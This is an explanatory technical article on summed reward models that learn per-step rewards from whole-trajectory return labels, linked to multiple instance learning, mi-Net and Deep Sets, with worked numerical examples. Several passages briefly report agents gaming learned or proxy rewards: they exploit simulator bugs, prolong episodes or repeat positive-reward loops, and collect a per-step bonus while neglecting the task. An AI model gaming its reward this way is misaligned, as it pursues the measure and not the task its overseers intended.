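# Learning step rewards from labels on whole trajectories: summed reward models and multiple instance learning

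## Scoring whole trajectories instead of single steps

A summed reward model learns to assign a numerical reward to each step of a trajectory (a complete course of behaviour) from scores given only to whole trajectories. These scores come from people or from programs that stand in for them. The model predicts a number for every step, and training adjusts its predictions until their sum is close to the trajectory's score. Researchers use such models in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and tends to learn more efficiently from a reward at every step than from a single score at the end. Outside reinforcement learning, the same problem is called multiple instance learning, where labels belong to collections of items rather than to individual items.

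### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts in an environment over a sequence of moments. The agent may be a robot's controller, a program that plays a video game, or a language model writing out a proof. At each moment it is in some state, meaning the description of the situation that it has to go on, and it takes an action. A new state follows, often partly by chance. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule. A state together with the action taken in it makes one step, and the steps of one episode, from the start until the task ends, make a trajectory:

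$$\tau = \big((s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps.

In the standard setting, each step has a numerical step reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. The return is the value of the whole trajectory, and the agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. An action with a low step reward can therefore be the right one, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game ten moves later.

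There is some choice in how rewards combine into a return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. When episodes have a known, fixed length the factor can simply be 1, and most work on trajectory scores makes that choice. The return is then the plain sum

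$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t).$$

Summing rewards without a discount is convenient, but it also assumes that the judge does not care when in a clip the good and bad moments occur. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note this assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they also sum without a discount.

### Why the reward has to be learned

All of this assumes that somebody can write down $R$. That is easy in a game, where the score can serve as the reward. Engineers can sometimes do it for robots and communication systems too, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists energy use, latency and collision rate among the measurable quantities from which such a reward can be built. Most tasks that people care about have no such convenient measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble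 an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A designer could write a rough approximation, but the agent will then maximise the approximation, often through behaviour that nobody wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of agents that exploit a bug in the simulator.

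A reward model is a learned replacement for the missing reward function. It is usually a neural network that maps each step to a number, and it is trained on human judgements of behaviour. Leike and colleagues describe the reward model as learning what to achieve, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to achieve it, using the model's output as its reward.

Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to reward directly. A reward model needs human judgement on only a small sample and then scores the rest. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work per task was enough to learn most of the simulated robotics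 tasks and Atari games the researchers tried, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Scoring whole trajectories relies on an assumption stated by Leike and colleagues: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. For example, a person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. The assumption does not always hold. Leike and colleagues note that if the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They think evaluation becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to come up with.

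### One score for the whole performance

The outcome or the performance as a whole, though, is very often easy to evaluate. A gymnastics judge gives a mark after the routine ends. A passenger rates the trip rather than each lane change. A program that checks mathematics answers compares only the last line with the answer key.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives two examples of why finer labels are hard to get. For a self-driving car, standard reinforcement learning would need a real number for every state-action pair the car passes through, and a human rater might refuse to provide them all or be too slow for the designer's purposes. For a user interface with several stages, asking users to rate each step takes more effort and may also produce worse labels, because users become less patient the more often they are asked, and their impatience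 affects their ratings.

Sometimes nobody knows what the step labels should be. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. Anyone can look at the finished pile and tell whether the job is done, but it is much harder to decide what score a single gripper movement should get.

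Whole-trajectory labels differ in how much information they give. A return label is a numerical score, in the simplest case the sum of the step rewards. An outcome label is a yes or no, such as whether the clothes ended up folded. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies labels that put each trajectory into one of several ordered categories, which are easier for people to give than exact numbers and more informative than a yes or no. Labels can also cover only part of a trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the learner receives one label per segment of an episode. This is the same as labelling whole trajectories when the episode is a single segment, and the same as the standard setting, with a reward for every step, when each segment is one step long.

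### Why the agent still needs step rewards

An agent can learn from labels on whole trajectories without any step rewards. A basic policy-gradient algorithm runs an episode and then makes every action in it more likely in proportion to the return. But the algorithm can't distinguish the actions that produced the return from the other actions in the episode, and the resulting errors average out only over many episodes. Efroni and colleagues note that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

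The difficulty of deciding which past actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome has long been called the credit assignment problem. Leike and colleagues give the example of working out which moves on a Go board led to winning the match. They count it as a merit of reward modelling that the agent, rather than the user, has to work this out. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate computers, leaves the problem unresolved. Its training procedure takes eight attempts at the same goal, computes one reward per attempt, and compares that reward with the group's average. Every step of an attempt then receives the same resulting number, so a wasted click in a successful attempt gets as much encouragement as the click that mattered. The system also scores individual steps, but it uses these scores only as an average over the attempt, and separate credit for each step is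 left to future work.

Step rewards make the problem much easier. An action cannot influence earlier rewards, so an algorithm that receives a reward at each step can evaluate each action using only the rewards that follow it. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) describes redistributing a trajectory's total reward over its steps as a way to turn the problem back into a standard one, to which existing reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

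Whole-trajectory labels can contain enough information to learn from. Efroni and colleagues assume that the label is a noisy sum of step rewards and that the learner knows which steps occurred. Under these assumptions, they bound the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses over all its episodes by not following the best policy from the start. The regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes (up to logarithmic factors), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Chatterji and colleagues obtain the same square-root growth from yes-or-no labels, without assuming that any underlying step reward exists. However, they assume a particular formula for the probability of a yes, and their bound worsens faster with longer episodes and more states than the best bounds for learners that see every step reward.

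### Trajectories as bags

Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with labels on groups of examples. Each group, called a bag, has a label, but the instances in it have none, at least during training. For example, several people might each carry a ring of keys, and we know only which of them can get into a certain room. The key rings are the bags and the keys are the instances. The learner may want to predict which other key rings open the door, or to find out which key opens it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, pointed out that learning rewards from scored trajectories has the same structure. A trajectory is a bag, a step is an instance, the return label is the bag's label, and the step reward is the unrecorded instance label. The correspondence matters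 because the multiple instance literature already had a model that scores each instance and sums the scores, as a summed reward model does. It was a version of a network called mi-Net.

The simplest multiple instance learning methods treat a bag as an unordered collection of unrelated instances, but the steps of a trajectory come in order, and the order may matter to the person who scores them. A memoryless (Markovian) reward depends only on the current state and action, while a history-dependent (non-Markovian) reward also depends on earlier steps, as when stirring is worth something only if the egg is already in the pan.

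### An example with three kinds of step

A small example shows what a summed reward model has to learn. Suppose there are only three kinds of step, A, B and C, each a particular action in a particular state. Their true rewards are 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The rewards are memoryless, so an A is worth 2 wherever it occurs. A judge has scored three trajectories by adding up these rewards without error.

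| Trajectory | Sum of true step rewards | Return label |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| ABC | 2 + 0 − 1 | 1 |
| BCC | 0 − 1 − 1 | −2 |

The learner sees the first column and the last. The middle column, with the true rewards in it, stays hidden.

An agent without step rewards can give every step of a trajectory the same credit, which is the trajectory's return minus the average return. The average of 4, 1 and −2 is 1, so each step of AAB gets +3, each step of ABC gets 0, and each step of BCC gets −3. Step B is worth nothing, yet it gets +3 in AAB and −3 in BCC. The A in ABC gets no credit, although A is the best kind of step. With enough trajectories these errors would average out, but here there are only three.

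A summed reward model instead assigns one number to each kind of step, chosen so that the numbers in every trajectory add up to its label. A single trajectory is not enough to determine these numbers. The label on AAB fits the true values of 2 for A and 0 for B, but it also fits 1 for A and 2 for B, or 0 for A and 4 for B. Efroni and colleagues note that step rewards generally cannot be recovered from their total. Each further trajectory rules out some of the candidates, because the model must give B the same number in AAB, ABC and BCC. The remaining questions are which step rewards the fit produces and whether they are the right ones.

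## Fitting a sum of step rewards to return labels

Training fits the step rewards of a summed reward model by least squares. If the only steps are A, B and C, it fits three numbers, one reward for each step. In a robot task, almost no step recurs exactly, so a neural network computes each step's reward, and training adjusts the network's parameters instead.

### The model and the loss

Let $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$ be the network's score for a step, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. The same network scores every step of every trajectory, and the predicted return is

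$$\hat G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

For $N$ trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ with return labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the loss is the average squared difference between label and prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - \hat G_\theta(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

The loss contains targets only for the totals and none for any single step.

If there are few distinct steps, no network is needed. Efroni and colleagues describe each trajectory by how often each state-action pair occurs in it, so that AAB becomes (2, 1, 0). Let $D$ be the matrix with one such row of counts per trajectory, and $y$ the list of labels. The estimated rewards are then

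$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that pulls the rewards slightly towards zero and guarantees that the inverse exists. The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every state-action pair, so the formula can't be used for tasks with camera images.

RUDDER, a method from 2019, is a less direct way to get step rewards that add up to the return. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes it, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory forward) reads the trajectory and predicts the final return after every step. A step's reward is the change in the prediction when the network reads that step. These changes add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) credits this idea with inspiring several current methods for language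 models. RUDDER trains a predictor of returns and computes the step rewards afterwards, whereas a summed reward model has the step rewards inside its loss. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes predicting a distant return as a hard optimisation problem.

### From a batch of trajectories to an update

One round of training goes as follows:

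1. Take a batch of trajectories with their return labels.
2. Run the reward network on every step of each trajectory.
3. Add up the step scores within each trajectory to get its predicted return.
4. Subtract the predicted return from the label. The difference is the return residual.
5. Square the residuals and average them over the batch.
6. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the network's parameters, and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the distance.

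Early and colleagues trained on one trajectory at a time with the optimiser Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's update to its recent gradients. They set some trajectories aside for validation, stopped training once the validation error had not improved for 20 to 50 passes through the data, and kept the model with the lowest validation error.

They fitted each model once, to a fixed collection of trajectories, whereas Ren and colleagues alternate between training the reward model and training the agent. The agent runs an episode, and the trajectory and its label go into a store. The reward model then gets several updates on batches from the store, and the agent trains on the new step rewards. This keeps the reward model trained on the kind of behaviour that the agent currently produces.

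### The gradient and a worked update

For one trajectory with label $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \big(y - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\big)^2 = -2\,\big(y - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

and the update is therefore

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\alpha\,\big(y - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

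The residual multiplies the whole sum, so every step in the trajectory receives the same error signal. The update raises all the step scores if the predicted return is too low and lowers them if it is too high. When each kind of step has its own score, a step that occurs twice contributes two equal terms, so its score moves twice as far as that of a step that occurs once. In a neural network, steps also share parameters, so raising one step's score tends to raise the scores of similar steps.

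The trajectory AAB has a label of 4. If all predictions start at zero and the learning rate is 0.05, the residual is 4, and each occurrence of a step adds 2 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.4 to that step's score. A occurs twice, so its score rises to 0.8, while B occurs once and rises to 0.4. The predicted return is now 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2, halfway to the label. But B's true reward is 0, so the update has wrongly credited it with 0.4.

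The other two trajectories begin to correct this. Each row of the table shows the prediction before the update and the step scores after it.

| Trajectory | Label | Predicted return | Residual | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ABC | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| BCC | −2 | 0.34 | −2.34 | 0.78 | 0.15 | −0.49 |

Fitting ABC changes the estimates very little, because at that point A is 1.2 too low, B is 0.4 too high and C is 1 too high, so the errors almost cancel in the total. Most of the correction comes from BCC, whose low label lowers the estimate for B once and for C twice. After one pass the estimates for the three kinds of step are in the right order, and after a second pass they are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77.

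However, B's score has started to rise again. With more passes, the scores settle near 1.83, 0.33 and −1.17, which reproduce all three labels exactly but are not the true rewards of 2, 0 and −1. ABC has the average composition of AAB and BCC, so its label adds no information, and the true rewards are one of many exact fits.

### Equal error signals do not mean equal rewards

Each update to a summed reward model spreads the residual evenly over the steps of a trajectory, but a step's learned reward accumulates the updates from every trajectory in which it occurs. In the first pass, A received 0.4 twice and −0.02 once, while C received −0.02 once and −0.234 twice. Their rewards diverged because A is common in the trajectory with the high label and C in the one with the low label.

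The fit learns different rewards for two steps when they occur in different proportions in trajectories with different labels. If a robot grasps and lifts exactly once each in every episode, both steps receive the same training signal throughout. If each step has its own score, starting from zero, the two end up with the same reward, even if only the grasp takes skill.

Even a method that spreads every label evenly over a trajectory can tell steps apart. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) build a reward model as a decision tree, which groups steps by simple rules. They estimate each trajectory's return from pairwise comparisons and divide it equally among the trajectory's steps. Each group's reward is the average share of the steps in it. Applied to the three labelled trajectories, this gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of 0.33 and C a reward of −0.33. The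 order is right, but AAB adds up to 2.33 instead of 4. Least squares would keep adjusting the rewards because a residual remains. However, Bewley and colleagues report that earlier work found the even split more robust than several more sophisticated methods.

The separation also appears in larger tasks. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) uses a related method on four simulated robots whose task is to move forward as fast as possible, with one score per episode. The learned step rewards rose almost steadily with the distance the robot covered in the step. This was a visual check of sampled steps, and forward motion is an easy signal to find because it also dominates the episode score.

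*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds that dividing trajectories into more segments of equal length speeds up learning from yes-or-no labels but makes no substantial difference when the labels are sums, even though shorter segments give each step a more specific error signal. The paper studies linear models and measures the agent's regret rather than the accuracy of its step rewards.

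### Sum or mean when lengths vary

When all trajectories have the same length, a sum and a mean differ only by a constant factor. When lengths vary, the choice depends on what the label measures. If it measures a total, such as distance covered or parts produced, then repeating the steps AAB should double the return, so a sum is right. If it rates quality, then AAB and AABAAB may deserve the same rating, and a mean fits better. *SeekJudge* averages its step scores so that an agent does not earn more by taking more steps to reach the same goal.

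The agent must also be trained on the mean of the step rewards. If it maximises their sum, it can still collect more reward by prolonging an episode whose steps have positive rewards.

Dividing both the label and the predicted sum by the length $T$ does something else. It keeps the sum as the definition of the return and changes only how much each trajectory counts, because

$$\big(y - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\big)^2 = T^2\left(\frac{y}{T} - \frac{\hat G_\theta(\tau)}{T}\right)^2$$

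If the model overestimates the reward of every step by 0.1, the squared residual is 25 for a trajectory of 50 steps and 2,500 for one of 500 steps. The plain loss therefore gives the longer trajectory a hundred times the weight for the same error per step. Ren and colleagues derive this weighting for a model that predicts the return from one step at a time. For that model, the best reward for a step is an average of return per step, with each trajectory weighted by the square of its length. Whether this weighting is desirable depends on the data. For example, a few very long episodes in which the agent got stuck and failed can dominate the fit.

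### A constant added to every step

Suppose the judge scores every trajectory six points higher, so that AAB, ABC and BCC get 10, 7 and 4. Step rewards of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C now fit, each 2 more than the true reward. As long as every episode lasts three steps, the extra 2 per step adds 6 to every return, so the best policy stays the same.

The zero point of the judge's scale matters once the agent can end an episode early. With the true rewards, an agent with only C steps ahead should stop, because each has a reward of -1. With the shifted rewards, each C has a reward of 1, so the agent should continue for as long as it can. Labels on trajectories of different lengths make this error less likely, because a fixed shift of six points is a different amount per step for each length. The constant added to each step's reward can't be determined from comparisons between clips of equal length,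 because it cancels out. For rewards learned from comparisons, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the harm from errors in the learned function depends on loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. If the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent gains by repeating it.

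Experiments from neighbouring fields show how strong the effect can be. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tests a method that learns rewards from demonstrations. When rewards were always positive, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment and the agent never learned the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, agents ended them sooner but succeeded less often than with rewards that could take either sign. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes this bias. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or leave early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other.

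A constant can also help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) varied the bonus that a simulated walker receives for each moment it stays upright. The agent walked best with a bonus of 1, measured without counting the bonus itself. With no bonus it had trouble discovering a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task. Bewley and colleagues choose a constant that shifts their estimated returns so that either the lowest or the highest is zero. The returns then all have the same sign, which they say helps the agent learn.

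### Scaling the labels and limiting the output

The error signal is proportional to the residual, so large labels produce large updates at the start of training. Early and colleagues had this problem in a version of the game Lunar Lander with episodes of up to 500 steps and returns in the hundreds. They divided all rewards by 100, which turned a return of 700 into 7. Dividing by a positive number scales every step reward by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting the average label from every target is riskier, because in trajectories of equal length it amounts to adding a constant to every step reward.

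Plain gradient descent also needs a much smaller learning rate for long trajectories, and scaling the labels does not change this. The update on AAB halved the residual, because it changed the predicted return by 2 × 0.05 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5 times the residual. For a trajectory of ten A steps, the factor would be 2 × 0.05 × 10² = 10, so the prediction would overshoot the label by nine times the original residual, and the next update would overshoot further still.

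The network's last layer determines which rewards it can predict. A linear output allows any number. In Lunar Lander, all the true step rewards were positive, but the models predicted negative rewards for some steps and compensated by making others too large. Early and colleagues switched to a leaky ReLU output, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones by a factor of a million. The task requires a memory of earlier steps, and all the models that had one improved. Some runs still got stuck at a high return error, and these produced more negative rewards than the others. The published results for this task cover only the better half of the runs.

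Early and colleagues also discuss stricter limits. An ordinary ReLU turns negative values into zero, so if all of a network's outputs start out negative, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. A sigmoid avoids that problem and keeps the output between 0 and 1, but the designer must know the largest possible reward to scale it. Any such limit assumes something about the task. For example, a model with non-negative output could not give step C its true reward of −1.

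### The cost of long trajectories

The residual can't be computed until the network has scored every step of the trajectory. In the simulated locomotion tasks that Ren and colleagues use, an episode can last 1,000 steps, while their batches for training the reward model hold 256. A single label would take almost four times as much computation as one of these batches. Memory use also grows, because the usual way of computing gradients stores the network's intermediate results for every step until the loss is available.

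Because the residual is a common factor in the gradient, a program can save memory by first scoring all the steps without storing anything for the gradient. It then computes the residual and goes through the trajectory again in short pieces, adding up the gradients. The result is exactly the same, but every step is scored twice. Ren and colleagues instead estimate the sum from a random sample of steps, which takes less computation but also changes which step rewards the model tends to learn.

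## Multiple instance learning and mi-Net

Scoring each item separately and then pooling the scores predates reward modelling. Multiple instance learning began with drug activity prediction, the task of predicting whether a molecule binds well to a target protein. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and one suitable shape is enough for it to bind. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape is responsible. The molecule is therefore the bag, and its shapes are the instances. Researchers still use two data sets from this problem as benchmarks. MUSK1 has 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total, and MUSK2 has 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, over 1,000 of which belong to a single molecule. Both data sets describe each shape with 166 numbers.

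The standard assumption of multiple instance learning is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. Let $y_j$ be 1 if instance $j$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The label of a bag with $m$ instances is then

$$Y = \max_{j=1,\dots,m} y_j$$

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, stress that positive and negative labels are not interchangeable. A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, while a positive label means only that at least one instance is positive. Swapping the labels therefore changes the problem the learner is solving.

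### Two networks

In *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016 preprint, published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2018), Wang, Yan and colleagues compared two networks whose names differ only in capitalization. mi-Net was their name for a design that other researchers had introduced in the early 2000s, and MI-Net was their own proposal.

mi-Net processes a bag as follows:

1. Three fully connected layers with 256, 128 and 64 units turn the raw description of each instance into 64 features. In a fully connected layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all its inputs, which here passes through a ReLU.
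2. A fourth layer, with one unit and a sigmoid, turns the 64 features into a probability $p_j$ that the instance is positive.
3. A pooling layer combines the probabilities of all the instances into one probability for the bag.

MI-Net starts with the same three layers, but it pools the features instead. The pooling layer combines the 64 features of every instance, one feature at a time, into 64 features for the whole bag. A final unit with a sigmoid then gives the bag's probability. If $h_j$ is the feature vector of instance $j$, $M$ the pooling function and $\sigma$ the sigmoid, the two networks compute

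$$P_{\text{mi-Net}} = M\big(\sigma(w \cdot h_1 + b), \dots, \sigma(w \cdot h_m + b)\big)$$

$$P_{\text{MI-Net}} = \sigma\big(w \cdot M(h_1, \dots, h_m) + b\big)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and the constant of the last unit. Both networks apply the same weights to every instance, so they can handle bags of any size. mi-Net is an instance-space model, because it scores the instances first and pools the scores. MI-Net is an embedding-space model, because it pools features into one description of the bag and predicts only the bag's label.

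Wang and colleagues tried three pooling functions. For mi-Net they are

$$M_{\max} = \max_j p_j, \qquad M_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m p_j, \qquad M_{\text{LSE}} = \frac{1}{r}\log\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \exp(r\,p_j)\Big]$$

The last is log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth compromise between the other two. It approaches the mean when the constant $r$ is small and the maximum when $r$ is large. For a bag with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.37, while log-sum-exp gives 0.44 for $r = 1$ and 0.79 for $r = 10$.

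Wang and colleagues write that all three functions satisfy the standard assumption, but the mean satisfies it only loosely. In their text benchmarks, a bag is a collection of newsgroup posts, and only 3% of the posts in a positive bag are about the target topic. A network that classified every post perfectly would give a positive bag an average score of about 0.03. The maximum does not have this problem, and it consistently worked best on the text benchmarks.

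Both networks train on the cross-entropy loss. For a bag with label $Y$ and predicted probability $P$, it is

$$\text{Loss} = -\big[\,Y \log P + (1 - Y)\log(1 - P)\,\big]$$

A positive bag costs 0.11 if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

The pooling function also determines which instances the network learns from. With the maximum, only the highest-scoring instance receives an error signal, so an early wrong guess about which instance is responsible tends to reinforce itself. The mean gives every instance's probability the same signal. Log-sum-exp divides the signal in proportion to $\exp(r\,p_j)$, so with $r = 1$ the instance with probability 0.9 gets 53% of it. Some reward models for language models' reasoning steps use weights of the same form, called softmax weights.

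The table shows the percentage of held-out bags that each network classified correctly. In the Elephant, Fox and Tiger datasets, each bag is a photograph, its instances are regions of the photograph, and its label is whether the animal is present.

| Data set | Bags | mi-Net | MI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSK1 | 92 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| MUSK2 | 102 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Elephant | 200 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Fox | 200 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
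| Tiger | 200 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| 20 text tasks, average | 100 each | 73.7 | 76.6 |

On the first five data sets, the networks are nearly tied. The largest gap is 0.9 points, or fewer than two photographs out of 200. Gaps this small are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues report whichever pooling function did best on each data set. MI-Net's advantage on text is more convincing, since it was ahead on 17 of the 20 tasks. A variant of MI-Net with a separate loss at each layer did better still, averaging 81.5% on text. However, all these figures measure how well the networks predict bag labels, not whether mi-Net's probabilities pick out the right instances, which is what matters for a reward model.

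### The changes in the reward version

Early and colleagues use the name mi-Net for a summed reward model with memoryless rewards. Wang and colleagues' paper contains no such network, and a sum is not among their pooling functions. The reward version changes everything after the feature layers:

| | mi-Net (Wang and colleagues) | Summed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bag label | yes or no | return, any real number |
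| Instance score | probability between 0 and 1 | step reward, any real number |
| Pooling | maximum, mean or log-sum-exp | sum |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |

The two models have the order of operations in common, score first and pool second.

The changes depend on each other. Three instances with probability 0.9 add up to 2.7, which is not a probability, and the cross-entropy would require the logarithm of 1 − 2.7, which is undefined. The scores must also be able to go below zero so that a step like C can lower its trajectory's total. Of the three original pooling functions, the mean is closest to a sum.

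Replacing the maximum with a sum also drops the standard assumption. With the true rewards of 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, the maximum would be 2 for AAB, 2 for ABC and 0 for BCC, because only the highest reward counts. The returns, which sum the rewards, are 4, 1 and −2. In a sum, a second A adds as much as the first, and each C cancels half of an A.

A bag's numerical label need not be the sum of its instances' labels. *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) describes multiple instance regression as a problem in which the bag's label is the label of a single instance, and the learner does not know which one. For example, a film critic who rated every film by its best scene would produce labels of this kind.

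### What each kind of model can represent

A sum of memoryless scores cannot represent a combination that is worth more than its parts. Suppose that step A, such as picking up a key, and step B, such as opening a locked door, are each worth 0 alone but worth 1 together. Fitting the labels for A alone and B alone exactly requires both scores to be 0, so the sum for the pair is also 0. The least-squares fit to the three labels gives each step a score of 1/3, so it predicts 1/3 for either step alone and 2/3 for the pair. More data of the same kind would not help. Adding a constant of −1 to the total and scoring each step 1 would fit all three labels, but the predicted value of a trajectory with neither step would then be −1 instead of 0.

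Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, describe a more general kind of model, which adds up features instead of scores and processes the total further. They prove that if the instances come from a countable set, meaning that one could list them one by one, a function $f$ of a bag $X$ ignores the order of the instances exactly when it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

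for some functions $\phi$ and $\rho$. Here $\phi$ turns each instance into a list of features, and $\rho$, the head of the network, turns the summed features into a prediction. In practice both are neural networks. A summed reward model is the special case in which $\phi$ produces one number, the step reward, and $\rho$ leaves the total unchanged.

The general form easily represents the key and door example. Let $\phi(A) = (1, 0)$ and $\phi(B) = (0, 1)$, and let $\rho$ return the smaller of the two totals. A alone has the totals (1, 0) and B alone has (0, 1), so both are worth 0, while A and B together have (1, 1) and are worth 1. A single count of steps would also fit these three labels if every A and every B counted 1 and $\rho$ subtracted 1 from the total, but it would wrongly make AA worth 1, since picking up the key twice does not open the door.

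The theorem doesn't fully cover steps described by real numbers, such as joint angles, because the real numbers are not countable. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) notes that, in this case, some functions that don't depend on order cannot take the form above, but every continuous one can if bags have at most $p$ instances and the network adds up $p$ features. For an episode of 1,000 steps, this guarantee would require 1,000 features.

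However, a nonlinear head doesn't give step scores. Adding A to an empty trajectory changes the prediction by 0, but adding it to a trajectory that contains B changes it by 1, so A has no single value. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) develops methods for estimating which instances influence the prediction of any trained bag model. These methods can help a person inspect a model, but A's score would still depend on the rest of the trajectory. If the 1 is divided equally between A and B, A gets 0.5 in a trajectory that contains B and 0 in any other. An agent that has just picked up the key therefore couldn't learn its reward for that step until the episode ended.

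Pooling features does not always rule out instance scores, though. MI-Net has a single unit as its head, and with mean pooling the order of the two operations makes no difference before the sigmoid:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m h_j\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(w \cdot h_j + b\big)$$

The right-hand side is an average of instance scores. The model no longer produces these scores if it pools by taking the maximum of each feature across instances, or if its head has nonlinear layers.

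None of these models takes the order of steps into account. They make the same prediction whether the stirring happens before or after the egg goes into the pan, unless the state description records whether the egg is there. Recurrent networks can distinguish the two orders.

### Whether bag labels teach instance labels

An experiment by Zaheer and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They trained a network on 100,000 sets of up to ten images of handwritten digits, with each set labelled only by the sum of its digits. They then tested it on sets of up to 50 images and counted a prediction as correct if it rounded to the exact sum. It did much better than recurrent networks of similar size. For sets of 50 images it was wrong about 40% of the time. Even a very good classifier misreads about 1% of such images, so its chance of making at least one mistake among 50 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or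 39%. The network had apparently learned to read single digits about as well as a network trained on labelled ones, though the evidence is indirect because only the accuracy of the sums was measured.

The digits were also an easy case, because Zaheer and colleagues chose them at random, so every digit appeared in many different combinations. Theoretical results also depend on this kind of variety. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) describes a result of Blum and Kalai for bags whose instances are drawn independently from one distribution. Under the standard assumption, learning from such bags reduces to ordinary learning with one-sided noise. If every instance inherits its bag's label, errors occur only among the instances labelled positive, because the labels from negative bags are all correct.

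The steps of a trajectory are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. Sabato and Tishby, in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011), give a simple example of what can go wrong with dependent instances, in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag is then positive, so a model that calls every instance positive predicts every bag label correctly, even though the labels contain no information about which instances are positive.

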